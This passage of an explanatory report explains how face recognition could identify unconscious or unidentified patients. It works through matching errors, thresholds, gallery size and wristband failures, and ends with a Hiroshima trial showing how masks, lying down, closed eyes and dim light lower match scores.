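# Identifying patients by face: how light, pose, expression, masks and stroke affect accuracy

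## How face matching works and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares a new photograph of a person with stored photographs of known people and computes how similar the faces are. Phone makers, border agencies and police have used it for years. Hospitals and ambulance services want to use it to identify patients who are unconscious, sedated, confused or unable to speak, so that staff can find their medical records.

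Misra, Cabeceiras and colleagues (2026), in *Prehospital Facial Recognition Technology*, simulated such a case for paramedics in Miami. An actor played an elderly patient who was alone at home, shivering, with a temperature of 102 °F and a heart rate of 128. The patient followed commands but answered "I don't know" to any question about identity. The paramedics could point a tablet at the patient's face, and if the app found a match, it showed a name, an emergency contact, a penicillin allergy and the hospital that had recently treated the patient for a urinary infection. The researchers had loaded the actor's photo into the app's database for only some of the paramedics. Dubai's ambulance service has announced a similar app for real patients, which checks the face against the national identity database of the United Arab Emirates (Biometric Update, *Dubai ambulances rolling out FRT to ID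 unconscious patients*, 2025).

Face matching compares a new photo of the patient, taken at the bedside or in the street (the probe photo), with a stored photo of a known person (the reference photo). Staff may compare the patient with the one person they think it is (a one-to-one check) or with everyone in a database (a one-to-many search). The software works in much the same way for both.

### From photograph to score

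A face recognition algorithm consists of a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator (National Academies, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024).

The detector finds the face in the picture. The software then locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate, crop and resize the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. This step, called alignment, requires a face that is large enough, bright enough and turned far enough towards the camera for the landmarks to show. *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone app built for a children's hospital in Seoul, which required a minimum of 30 pixels between the irises and allowed the head to turn at most 40 degrees sideways and 15 degrees up or down.

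Many systems shrink the aligned face to 112 × 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. Extra megapixels therefore do little for the match once the face fills a reasonable part of the frame, though they can help a human reviewer compare the two photos. Focus and exposure still matter, because a dark or blurred face stays dark or blurred when shrunk.

The feature extractor turns this small picture into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face from then on. In current systems the extractor is a deep convolutional neural network, which has many layers. The first layer averages and combines neighbouring pixels in many different ways, and each later layer does the same to the output of the one before, until the result no longer resembles a picture. No single number in the template measures the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. *Frankenstein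 in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026), an essay that argues for abolishing the technology, gives sizes for a typical system: about 2 million pixel values in the original scene, 5 landmarks, 12,544 pixels after alignment and 512 numbers in the template.

Templates are directly comparable only if the same network made them. When *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) directly compared templates from different networks, the right person was the top match in fewer than 1% of searches, and one-to-one checks did no better than chance. A mathematical conversion recovered most of the lost accuracy. A hospital that changes its software must convert its stored templates or compute new ones from the reference photos, which is a reason to keep the photos.

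The comparator takes two templates and returns one number, the similarity score. A common choice is cosine similarity, which *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) calls the fundamental metric in leading systems. It treats each template as an arrow in space and measures the angle between the arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two templates number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a template's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, suppose templates had three numbers instead of 512, and the reference was (1, 2, 2) and the probe (2, 1, 2). The top line would be 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each template would have length √9 = 3, so the bottom line would be 9 and the similarity 8/9, or about 0.89. Arrows that point the same way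 score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1. Doubling every number in the probe would not change the similarity, which depends only on the arrows' directions.

### What the network learns to ignore

Light, expression, head position and camera noise all change the pixels in a photograph of a face, but the network has to produce nearly the same template for the same person each time. Developers train it on photographs labelled with identities, adjusting its internal weights until pictures of one person give templates that lie close together and pictures of different people give templates that lie far apart. According to the National Academies, Facebook's researchers made a large jump in accuracy in 2014 with a network trained on 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. Training sets now range from tens of thousands of people to tens of millions.

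Training is deliberately made harder than the task the network will eventually perform. During training, the network must assign each photo to the right person among thousands by comparing the photo's template with a central direction for each person. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) reviews the two best-known training rules, CosFace and ArcFace, which both lower the photo's score against the correct person. CosFace subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine of the angle between the template and that person's central direction, while ArcFace adds a fixed amount to the angle. If CosFace subtracts 0.35, for example, a photo that scores 0.70 against its own person counts as only 0.35, and training continues until the reduced score is higher than the photo's score against anyone else. This creates a gap between different people's templates,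 which leaves some room for error when photos are worse than those in the training set.

A network learns to discount a change in appearance by training on pictures of the same people with and without it. Training sets include many examples of smiles, sunlight and new haircuts. According to the National Academies, developers rarely train on images from the place where a system will run. Researchers assembled several of the best-known training and test collections from the Web, where few named photographs show a person with a tube taped to the mouth. Suppliers keep their training sets secret, and some may include hospital pictures. Without evidence that a supplier's set does, it is safer to assume that the network has trained on few pictures of sick patients and that its accuracy on ordinary photographs will not carry over to them.

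### The threshold and the two errors

A paramedic needs a yes or a no, but the comparator produces only a number, so the software declares a match when that number is at or above a threshold. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, often on the supplier's advice. *City Sentinel* (2026), a camera surveillance system, uses a cosine of 0.35, while the Seoul app requires 95%. The Seoul app compares the positions of 27 facial landmarks and expresses the result as a percentage, so the two thresholds are on unrelated scales and the higher figure doesn't mean the app is stricter.

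The National Academies stress that a score of 95% does not mean a 95% chance that the two photos show the same person. Each developer picks its own scale. Ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but others run from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3. No standard governs what the values mean.

Two kinds of wrong answer are possible once both photos have yielded a template, and each has its own rate:

- **False match rate:** the number of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, divided by all comparisons between different people.
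- **False non-match rate:** the number of comparisons of a person with their own reference photo that score below the threshold, divided by all such same-person comparisons.

Some invented scores show how the two are linked. Ten patients, each compared with their own reference photo, score 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.24. Ten comparisons between different people score 0.44, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.05. The two lists overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some comparisons.

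| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Correct decisions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 15 (75%) |
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 17 (85%) |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 16 (80%) |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that at the extreme the software rejects everybody, so the false match rate falls to zero and the false non-match rate rises to one. (NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the main public tests of these algorithms.) Only a better algorithm or better photographs can reduce both errors together, by reducing the overlap between the two lists of scores.

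The last column, which is what people usually mean by accuracy, is the least useful. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.50 both give 80%. At 0.30 the software wrongly matches three pairs of strangers, and each of those matches could open the wrong patient's record and show the wrong allergies. At 0.50 it makes no false matches but fails to identify four patients. A hospital would strongly prefer one of these outcomes to the other, but it couldn't tell them apart from the accuracy percentage alone.

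Accuracy also depends on the mix of comparisons. Jeon and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.99% in Seoul, from 8,898 correct results in 8,899 comparisons. Only 286 of those compared a child with the child's own template. The other 8,613 compared different children, so an app that rejected every face would have scored 96.8%. If the app had failed to recognise the child in 100 of the 286 same-child comparisons, it would still have scored 98.9%. Separate figures for the two kinds of comparison are more informative. The app accepted 285 of the 286 same-child comparisons and made no false matches in the other 8,613. These are good results, but a test of only 62 children cannot show that the false match rate is as low as, say, one in a million.

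Patrick Grother, who administers the NIST tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that no single percentage can express an algorithm's accuracy. Testers instead fix the rate of one type of error and report the rate of the other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives a recent example, an algorithm ranked in the middle of a field of more than 350. At a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a million comparisons between different people, Iris ID's software wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person comparisons. The test used border photographs, and the figure holds only for pictures of that kind.

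A threshold chosen this way can also give a different false match rate when used on a different group of people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) shows operators how to pick a threshold for a target false match rate, and warns that the rate varies with ethnicity, age and sex. The National Academies report that most algorithms produce more false matches among women, the very young and the very old, with rates differing between some groups by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand. A threshold tuned on working-age travellers may therefore give a higher false match rate than intended on a geriatric ward.

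### When there is no score at all

Both rates leave out patients whose pictures never reach the comparator. A scan in which the software finds no usable face is called a failure to acquire. The vocabulary standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, defines the failure-to-acquire rate as the proportion of a specified set of capture attempts that fail, but the tester decides which attempts to include and what counts as a failure. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same camera.

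The omission can flatter a system badly. Suppose a ward scans 100 patients, all of whom have reference photos. The software finds no usable face in 20 of the pictures and wrongly rejects 4 of the remaining 80. Its false non-match rate is 4 in 80, or 5%. The number of patients left without a name is 24. In general:

share left unidentified = failure to acquire + (1 − failure to acquire) × false non-match rate

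which here gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. A study that discards unusable pictures before it starts counting reports only the 5%. A study that lumps everything together has a different weakness. Jeon and colleagues recorded each scan as a pass or a fail, and their one failure was a patient whose face lay under a compression bandage. That tells a nurse that the scan did not work, without showing whether the app found no face or found one and scored it too low.

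### Where a clinical photograph can go wrong

The distinction matters at the bedside because each step of the software fails differently, and only the first failure is obvious.

The detector may find no face. A dark room, a mask and straps, or a head half buried in a pillow can remove the contrasts it depends on. The user then gets no score and knows to try again.

The software may put the landmarks in the wrong place. Closed or swollen lids make the eyes harder to locate, tape can hide the corners of the mouth, and a droop on one side of the face lowers one corner of the mouth. If the eyes in the cropped picture are 35 pixels apart and the software aligns the face by the eyes alone, placing one eye 6 pixels too low will tilt the whole face by about 10 degrees before the network receives it. Landmark errors carry forward into the template, as da Hora points out, and nothing later in the process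 corrects them. According to research cited in *CipherFace* (2025), detection accounts for up to 42% of a system's overall performance and alignment for another 6%. Those figures are second-hand and are not shares of failed patient scans, but they suggest that accuracy depends a good deal on the steps before comparison.

Matching can also fail when the software finds and aligns the face correctly but the face itself has changed. The template then points in a different direction from the reference. In the three-number example, the reference (1, 2, 2) and the probe (2, 1, 2) had a similarity of 0.89. If swelling or slack muscles changed the probe's middle number from 1 to −1, the similarity would drop to 4/9, or 0.44, and software with a threshold of 0.50 would reject the right person.

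Misplaced landmarks and a shifted template both produce the same kind of low score as a stranger's face. In the National Academies' example, a sharp passport photo and a badly focused picture of the same person can score as low as two good photos of unrelated people. "No match" at the bedside may therefore mean that the patient is someone else or that the picture was bad, and staff cannot tell which from the score alone. Very poor pictures, such as extremely overexposed ones, also sometimes produce falsely high scores between strangers.

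Some systems therefore check the picture before comparing it. These checks can measure focus, lighting, noise, head position and expression, and prompt the user to try again. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* divides their errors into rejecting a good picture, which wastes time, and accepting a bad one, which leads to a recognition error later. NIST tested the checks on border photographs, with the matching threshold set so that accurate algorithms wrongly rejected 1% of same-person comparisons. A perfect check would have removed all of those errors by discarding the worst 1% of pictures, but the checks tested did not always give low marks to the pictures that later failed. A patient's photo may pass a quality check and still fail to match.

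### Recognising a person and diagnosing a face

Other medical software also analyses faces, and vendors often sell it under the same name. *Review on Facial-Recognition-Based Applications in Disease Diagnosis* (Qiang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) surveys programs that look for genetic syndromes, hormonal disorders, facial paralysis and stroke. These programs also begin by detecting a face and extracting features, but they output a category, such as patient or healthy control, instead of a name, and they need no reference photo of the individual. Software that infers pain or anger from a face also belongs in this group.

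A stroke detector must pick up a mouth that droops on one side, but an identity matcher has to ignore it. Qiang and colleagues describe one program that separated 105 people with facial paralysis from 75 without it, with an accuracy of 91.25%. That figure does not show whether an identity matcher would match any of the 105 to their own passport photos.

Confusing face analysis with face recognition can also make recognition seem less accurate than it is. The National Academies discuss *Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 study which found that commercial programs classified up to 35% of African women as men. Many people took this for the error rate of face recognition, but the programs classified gender and could not identify anyone. Recognition algorithms given photos of cooperative subjects wrongly reject fewer than 1% of them. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and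 facial analysis evaluations* reports that NIST now tests recognition and face analysis in separate programmes.

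## Choosing between confirming a patient and searching for one

A nurse checking whether the sleeping patient in bed 12 is the person on the chart needs a one-to-one check. An ambulance crew trying to identify an unconscious man needs a one-to-many search of a gallery, the set of people whose reference photos the system holds. A threshold that suits one task may be unsafe for the other.

### Patients with the wrong chart or no wristband

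*Check the Wristband* (Rosenthal, 2003) describes a mistake that a one-to-one check could catch. A nurse collecting a 28-year-old woman for surgery picked up the chart beside her, which belonged to someone else. The nurse read out the name and the operation, and the woman, who was very anxious, agreed with both. She was already on the operating table when a nurse anesthetist read her wristband and found the error.

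Wristbands can also be wrong or missing. The most quoted figures come from a 1991 survey of 712 US hospitals, which Rosenthal traces to a 1993 paper by Renner, Howanitz and Bachner. Rosenthal gives an error rate of 5.5%. Other accounts of the same survey give 67,289 errors and a rate of 2.7%, which implies about 2.5 million checks. Both rates could be right if one was calculated from all the wristbands together and the other by averaging the hospitals' rates, which gives more weight to small hospitals with high error rates. In all the accounts, about half of the errors were missing bands, and most of the rest were bands with conflicting, incomplete, wrong or illegible details. Only 0.5% of the errors were bands that belonged to another patient. Even at the higher error rate, that is about one in every 3,600 bands checked.

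Hospitals that keep counting wristband errors seem to make fewer of them. Peter Howanitz, who ran a follow-up study in 142 institutions, said in CAP Today's *Fixing the flaws in ID* that at many of them, more than 10% of patients had no wristband at the start. According to Rosenthal, two years of monitoring cut the errors by more than half.

Newer audits still find patients without a correct, readable wristband. Rodrigues and Valente (2018), in *Patient identification, patient safety and clinical audit*, checked 3,539 patients in Porto in 2017 and found 113 without a band, 19 with an unreadable one and 1 with the wrong name. Gorman and Callanan (2022), in *Cross sectional study of wristband compliance in St Vincent's University Hospital*, found a correct, scannable band on 448 of 498 patients in Dublin, or 90%. Patients had removed most of the missing bands. The results were much worse for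 critically ill patients in *Effectiveness of implementing an improvement cycle*, where only half had a band at the first assessment and only 32% had one that was legible and correct. An improvement programme raised the share with any band to 85%. Critically ill patients are also the least able to give their names, so a second way of checking would be most useful in intensive care.

### Patients without a name

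Far fewer patients arrive with no known identity. Misra and colleagues cite studies that put them at 0.14% to 0.54% of emergency department visits in North America, which would have meant 178,000 to 689,000 patients in the US in 2018. The paper's abstract quotes only the upper figure. Ambulances brought in between 65% and 81% of these patients.

A search can identify only people in the gallery, and many unidentified patients may not be in it. *The problem of unconscious and unidentified patients in emergency department admissions* (Acar and Tekin, 2024) reviewed three years of records from an emergency department in Turkey. Ambulances brought in 1,324 unidentified patients with altered consciousness, of whom 1,048 were foreign nationals. The most common causes were traffic accidents, assaults, drug use, and fainting or seizures. Doctors discharged 903 patients after treatment and admitted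 32. Another 351 left unattended, and 38 died in the department.

A local hospital or national identity database is unlikely to have a photo of someone who has recently arrived in the country. Some of the accident and assault victims would also have had injured faces. A supplier's figures for enrolled volunteers would be a poor guide to how many of these 1,324 people could have been identified by a search.

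### How false matches grow with the gallery

A one-to-many search gives a stranger one chance of matching by mistake for each person in the gallery, compared with a single chance in a one-to-one check.

Write FMR for the false match rate and N for the number of people in the gallery. A single comparison with a stranger avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them avoid one with probability (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

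chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, the chance of a false match in a search is very close to N × FMR. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the example of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats at a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 such visitors a day produce about five false matches.

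At the same one-in-a-million false match rate, a search is much more likely to return a stranger when the gallery is larger. With 200,000 people, the chance of returning at least one stranger is 1 − 0.999999^200,000, or 18.1%. With 10 million, almost every search would return at least one.

Suppose an ambulance service searches a gallery of 200,000 reference photos for 1,000 unknown patients, 400 of whom are in it. The false match rate is one in a million, the false non-match rate is 10%, and the software finds a face in every picture. It correctly matches 360 of the 400 patients in the gallery and misses 40. Each of the 1,000 searches also has an 18.1% chance of returning at least one wrong person. About 109 of the 600 patients who are not in the gallery get a wrong name, as do about 7 of the 40 whom the software missed. For about 65 of the 360 correct matches, the search returns a wrong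 name as well as the right one.

The table also shows what happens if poor pictures raise the false non-match rate to 30%. Its last column uses a stricter threshold, explained below.

| What the crew sees | Good pictures (10% false non-matches) | Poor pictures (30%) | Stricter threshold, good pictures (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right name | 295 | 229 | 339 |
| The right name and at least one wrong one | 65 | 51 | 1 |
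| Only wrong names | 116 | 131 | 2 |
| No name | 524 | 589 | 658 |

Poor pictures reduce correct matches from 360 to 280 and raise misses from 40 to 120. They also make the names that appear less trustworthy. Among patients who get any name, the share who get only wrong ones rises from 24% with good pictures to 32% with poor ones. The false match rate is the same in both cases, but with poor pictures fewer of the names shown are correct.

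Real pictures could reduce accuracy more than this, since poor quality can also raise the false match rate. Grother shows that both error rates rise as the head turns away from the camera, and that a face only 32 × 24 pixels can get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's.

Some systems have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, say eight, for a person to review. Police investigators often work this way. In the example, such a system would return eight strangers for each of the 600 patients who are not in the gallery, and the crew would have to reject every one.

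### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the N comparisons in a search are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, which is not true of real galleries. Relatives look alike and often use the same hospital. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population according to Grother, are especially hard to tell apart. All the comparisons in a search also use the same probe photo, so if blur raises its score against one stranger, it may do so against many. If a gallery holds one person under two names, an apparent false match between them is a filing error. Some algorithms also keep the rate of false matches per search roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula would overstate their errors for large galleries.

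The number of false matches depends on the make-up of the gallery as well as its size. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Members of the smaller group falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, members of the larger group once in 10 million, and nobody matches across the groups. If the system searches for 1,000 unenrolled people from each group, the smaller group produces about 200 false matches (1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000) and the larger group 8. The average is about one false match in every ten searches, but the rate is about one in five for the smaller group and one in 125 for the larger.

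False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. Grother reports that, at the same threshold, one company's 2023 algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

### Which error does more harm

Doctors who cannot find a patient's record do not know the patient's allergies, medication, medical history or any earlier infections with resistant bacteria, according to Misra and colleagues. Unidentified patients also have more hospital admissions, longer stays and higher mortality. Part of this difference is probably due to how ill or badly injured they are when they arrive, so finding their records would not remove all of it.

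A wrong record contains the same kinds of information, but about someone else. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's allergies can choose drugs with that in mind, but one who reads "no known allergies" in a stranger's file may give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. A stranger's medication list could lead staff to reverse a blood thinner that the patient never took.

Blood groups carry a similar risk. If a hospital has no record for a patient, it can give group O red cells until the laboratory has tested a sample, but a blood group from the wrong patient's record might tempt staff to skip a step. Rosenthal puts the chance of receiving blood meant for another patient at roughly 1 in 20,000. Many of those patients happen to be compatible with the blood, so the chance of a serious reaction is lower, at about 1 in 600,000. PSNet, a US patient safety site, attributes about two thirds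 of errors in giving blood products to misidentifying the recipient.

Wrong-patient errors of all kinds are common and widely studied. ECRI (2016), a US patient safety organisation, analysed 7,613 of them from 181 healthcare organisations. In one case, a team mistakenly did not resuscitate a patient in cardiac arrest. The organisations reported these errors voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher.

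For an unknown patient, a wrong record will often be worse than none, which is a reason to set a strict threshold. NIST ranks one-to-many algorithms at a threshold that allows three false positives per 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. In a gallery of 200,000, that requires a false match rate of about 1.5 in 100 million comparisons. The last column of the table assumes that such a threshold raises the false non-match rate from 10% to 15%. The 15% is an invented figure, and a hospital would have to measure its own rate.

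On that assumption, the stricter threshold finds 20 fewer patients but cuts the number who get only wrong names from 116 to 2. The looser threshold is better only if failing to find a record does nearly six times as much harm as showing a wrong one (114 ÷ 20 = 5.7). That seems unlikely if staff act on the name straight away. If they always confirm it first, for example by phoning the emergency contact, a wrong name does less harm, so a somewhat lower threshold is easier to justify.

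For the nurse checking bed 12, the main problem is false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 inpatients have the wrong chart. At a false match rate of one in a million, the software would almost certainly flag all five, but with a false non-match rate of 10% it would also reject about 100 patients whose charts are correct. Only 1 alarm in 21 would be real, and nurses would soon learn to ignore them. A lower threshold, with a false match rate of one in 1,000, would cause fewer false alarms and still flag each mix-up 99.9% of the time. A ward can therefore use a lower threshold for one-to-one checks than an ambulance service can for searches, provided that nurses use another form of identification when the software rejects a patient.

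Some searches fall between the two. If a confused patient has wandered out of a ward, staff can search the 500 people currently in the building instead of every past patient. As in the casino example, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison gives this search a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match. Border agencies similarly compare passengers at the gate with the people booked on that flight.

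### Whose photos are in the gallery

In the worked example, a perfect algorithm would find all 400 enrolled patients, only 40 more than the imperfect one. If the hospital raised enrolment from 40% to 60%, the imperfect algorithm would find 540. A larger gallery would also produce more false matches, so the hospital might have to raise the threshold, but it would still gain more from enrolling more patients than from a better algorithm.

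Every source of photos leaves some people out. The app in the Miami trial relies on patients to enrol themselves, a hospital's own files cover only its past patients, and a national database may omit visitors. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) points out that even border agencies, which know from the passenger list whom to expect, may have no earlier photo of some travellers. When a photo is missing, the person at the camera sees only that the software found no match, not why.

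Old photos are less reliable, especially photos of children. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a face search company, was tested on a gallery of 1.6 million people. Among people whose reference photos were taken in their early teens, the algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males ten years later. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60. A photo taken ten years ago may be good enough for a patient of 50, but a hospital that treats teenagers should replace their photos much sooner.

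The quality of a reference photo matters more than that of any single probe photo, because the software uses the reference photo in every later comparison. If a mask or an oxygen tube covers part of the face at enrolment, that part is missing from every comparison. A tiny or blurred reference photo may also be wrongly matched when staff search for other people. Where possible, staff should take the photo while the patient is awake, in even light, facing the camera and with nothing over the face. For planned surgery, they should take it before the operation.

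Several reference photos are better than one. Grother and colleagues simulated boarding 567 flights of 420 passengers each. With one earlier photo per passenger, the best algorithm recognized everyone on 428 flights. With an average of six, it recognized everyone on 545. A hospital could add a photo at each admission, which would also keep the file up to date as the patient ages or loses weight.

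If a clerk attaches the reference photo to another patient's record at admission, every later one-to-one check will confirm the wrong identity. Staff therefore need to establish the patient's identity by some other means before they take the photo.

### What NIST's one-to-many tests show

At a conference in June 2026, Grother said that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the gallery contains a photo of the person that is not too old, and the new picture is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. He listed very poor pictures, long-term ageing, children and injury as the main remaining sources of error.

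Companies still compete over the small remaining differences. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests, including a search of police mugshots of 12 million people. It also said its errors on visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include the error rates themselves.

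Reports on earlier rounds do give rates. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC, one of the leading developers, missed 0.15% of people with a threshold in place. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in the March 2025 round, Keyless, ranked 11th, put the right person first in 99.93% of searches. Those searches compared webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. They used no threshold and counted only people who were in the gallery, so the figure doesn't measure how often the software would return a stranger for someone who wasn't in it.

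A larger gallery makes misses more common too, because the threshold has to rise to keep false matches rare. In the 2021 airport simulations, the best algorithm missed 0.13% of passengers in galleries of 420 and 0.61% in galleries of 42,000, with false positives held at 1 in 3,333 searches. Grother and colleagues found that making the gallery 100 times larger often tripled the error rate. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than gallery size.

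Hospitals should treat all these rates as the best they can expect. The main collection in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) contains 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photos of 12.3 million people. NIST attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

The best algorithms can match much worse photos. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, even from pictures in which he had turned his head 90 degrees or tilted it 55 degrees up or down. Searches with other pictures of him failed, and in one case he was not among the top 50 candidates. Grother is one healthy man, and the photos in NIST's main tests come from police stations and borders, so neither his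 experiment nor those tests measure how often a search would miss a patient with closed eyes and an oxygen mask.

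## A hospital test of light, posture, closed eyes and masks together

A patient on a ward at night may be lying down in the dark with closed eyes and a mask on. Tests that change one of these conditions at a time don't show their combined effect. Sadahide, Itoh and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition*, photographed 100 eye-surgery patients at Hiroshima University Hospital in every combination of these four conditions. The patients had a mean age of 68 years. Of the 100, 66 were men and 46 wore glasses.

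### Nineteen pictures of each patient

On the day of admission, one ophthalmologist photographed each patient with an iPad in a windowless examination room. For the reference photo, the patient sat upright without a mask, eyes open, in bright light. The ophthalmologist then photographed the patient in all 16 combinations of mask (on or off), position (sitting or lying on the back), eyes (open or closed) and light (bright or dim). Two more pictures imitated sleep, with the patient lying on the right or left side, unmasked, eyes closed, in dim light. That makes 19 pictures per patient and 1,900 in all.

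The bright light averaged 656 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) on a sitting patient and 536 lux on one lying down. The dim light was 3 to 4 lux, far below the 60 lux that the researchers took as the upper limit for a ward at night. The mask covered the face from the tip of the nose to the chin.

The matching software came from Glory, a Japanese company. It extracted about 2,000 features from each face and made a one-to-one check against the patient's own reference photo. Glory's score is the cosine similarity moved onto a scale from 0 to 1:

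score = 0.5 × cosine similarity + 0.5

A cosine of 0 therefore becomes a score of 0.5. The researchers also ran 158,400 comparisons between different patients, the number needed to compare each of the 1,600 pictures from the 16 combinations with the reference photos of the other 99 patients.

### How much each change lowered the score

| Position | Eyes | Light | Mean score, no mask | Mean score, mask |
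|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | Open | Bright | 0.785 | 0.714 |
| Sitting | Closed | Bright | 0.767 | 0.688 |
| Sitting | Open | Dim | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| Sitting | Closed | Dim | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| On the back | Open | Bright | 0.710 | 0.659 |
| On the back | Closed | Bright | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| On the back | Open | Dim | 0.703 | 0.656 |
| On the back | Closed | Dim | 0.691 | 0.636 |
| On the right side | Closed | Dim | 0.701 | not tested |
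| On the left side | Closed | Dim | 0.702 | not tested |
| Wrong person, all conditions | | | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

When only one thing changed from the standard condition in the first row, closed eyes lowered the mean score by 0.018, dim light by 0.044, a mask by 0.071, and lying on the back by 0.075. Lying on the back lets gravity reshape the soft parts of the face.

In bright light, wearing a mask, lying down and closing the eyes together caused a loss of 0.147, close to the 0.164 total of their separate losses (0.071 for the mask, 0.075 for lying down and 0.018 for closed eyes). Closing the eyes caused a larger loss with a mask (0.021 on average) than without one (0.013), probably because the eyes make up much of the face that is still visible.

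Dim light doesn't fit this pattern. It lowered the result by 0.044 for unmasked sitting patients, but by less than 0.01 for patients on their backs, with or without a mask. This may be partly because, in the dim pictures of patients on their backs, a gauze-covered operating microscope lit the front of the face. Light from a corridor or a bedside monitor is less well aimed, so the losses may be larger on a real ward.

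### Why most of these losses did no harm

Sadahide and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score that gave no false matches, which was 0.642 for unmasked faces and 0.620 for masked ones. The software automatically detected whether the patient was wearing a mask.

Without a mask, the software matched 798 of 800 pictures (99.7%). With a mask, it matched 727 of 800 (90.8%). In the night-time sleeping conditions (lying on the back or either side, unmasked, eyes closed, dim light), it matched 298 of 300. Of those 300 pictures, 100 are also among the 800 unmasked ones, so the two sets may share failures.

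The software still identified unmasked patients well, even though many of their scores had fallen a long way. When a patient lies down and closes their eyes in bright light, their score drops on average from 0.785 to 0.699, which is still 0.057 above the threshold. The software gives the same answer at both scores, but the lower score leaves less room for a further drop.

A masked patient's score is closer to the lower threshold than an unmasked patient's, even when the patient is sitting in bright light with open eyes. In that condition, masked patients average 0.714, which is 0.094 above the threshold. Lying down reduces the gap to 0.039, and closing the eyes reduces it to 0.018.

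Those are averages, and patients differ in how much their scores drop. The standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores spread around the average, was only 0.004 in the standard condition but 0.027 for masked patients lying down with closed eyes. Their average was only 0.018 above the threshold, which is less than the standard deviation, so a good many of them will score below the threshold.

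### Where the 73 masked failures fall

The software matched all 200 pictures of sitting, masked patients with open eyes, in bright and dim light, and 99 of the 100 with closed eyes in bright light. The other 72 failures must come from the remaining five combinations.

The means and standard deviations are enough to estimate how the 73 failures divide among the eight combinations. If the scores in each combination follow a bell curve, the share below 0.620 depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is above that threshold. For a masked patient lying down with open eyes in bright light, the mean is 0.039 above it, or 1.7 standard deviations, which puts about 4.5% of patients below the threshold. The same calculation for all eight combinations predicts 67 failures, close to the actual 73. The last column below gives the reported number of failures where there is one. The other entries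 are estimates, scaled so that the column totals 73.

| Masked patient | Gap between mean and threshold | Standard deviation | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, eyes open, bright | 0.094 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Sitting, eyes open, dim | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Sitting, eyes closed, bright | 0.068 | 0.021 | 1 |
| Sitting, eyes closed, dim | 0.044 | 0.026 | about 5 |
| On the back, eyes open, bright | 0.039 | 0.023 | about 5 |
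| On the back, eyes open, dim | 0.036 | 0.022 | about 5 |
| On the back, eyes closed, bright | 0.018 | 0.027 | about 27 |
| On the back, eyes closed, dim | 0.016 | 0.027 | about 30 |

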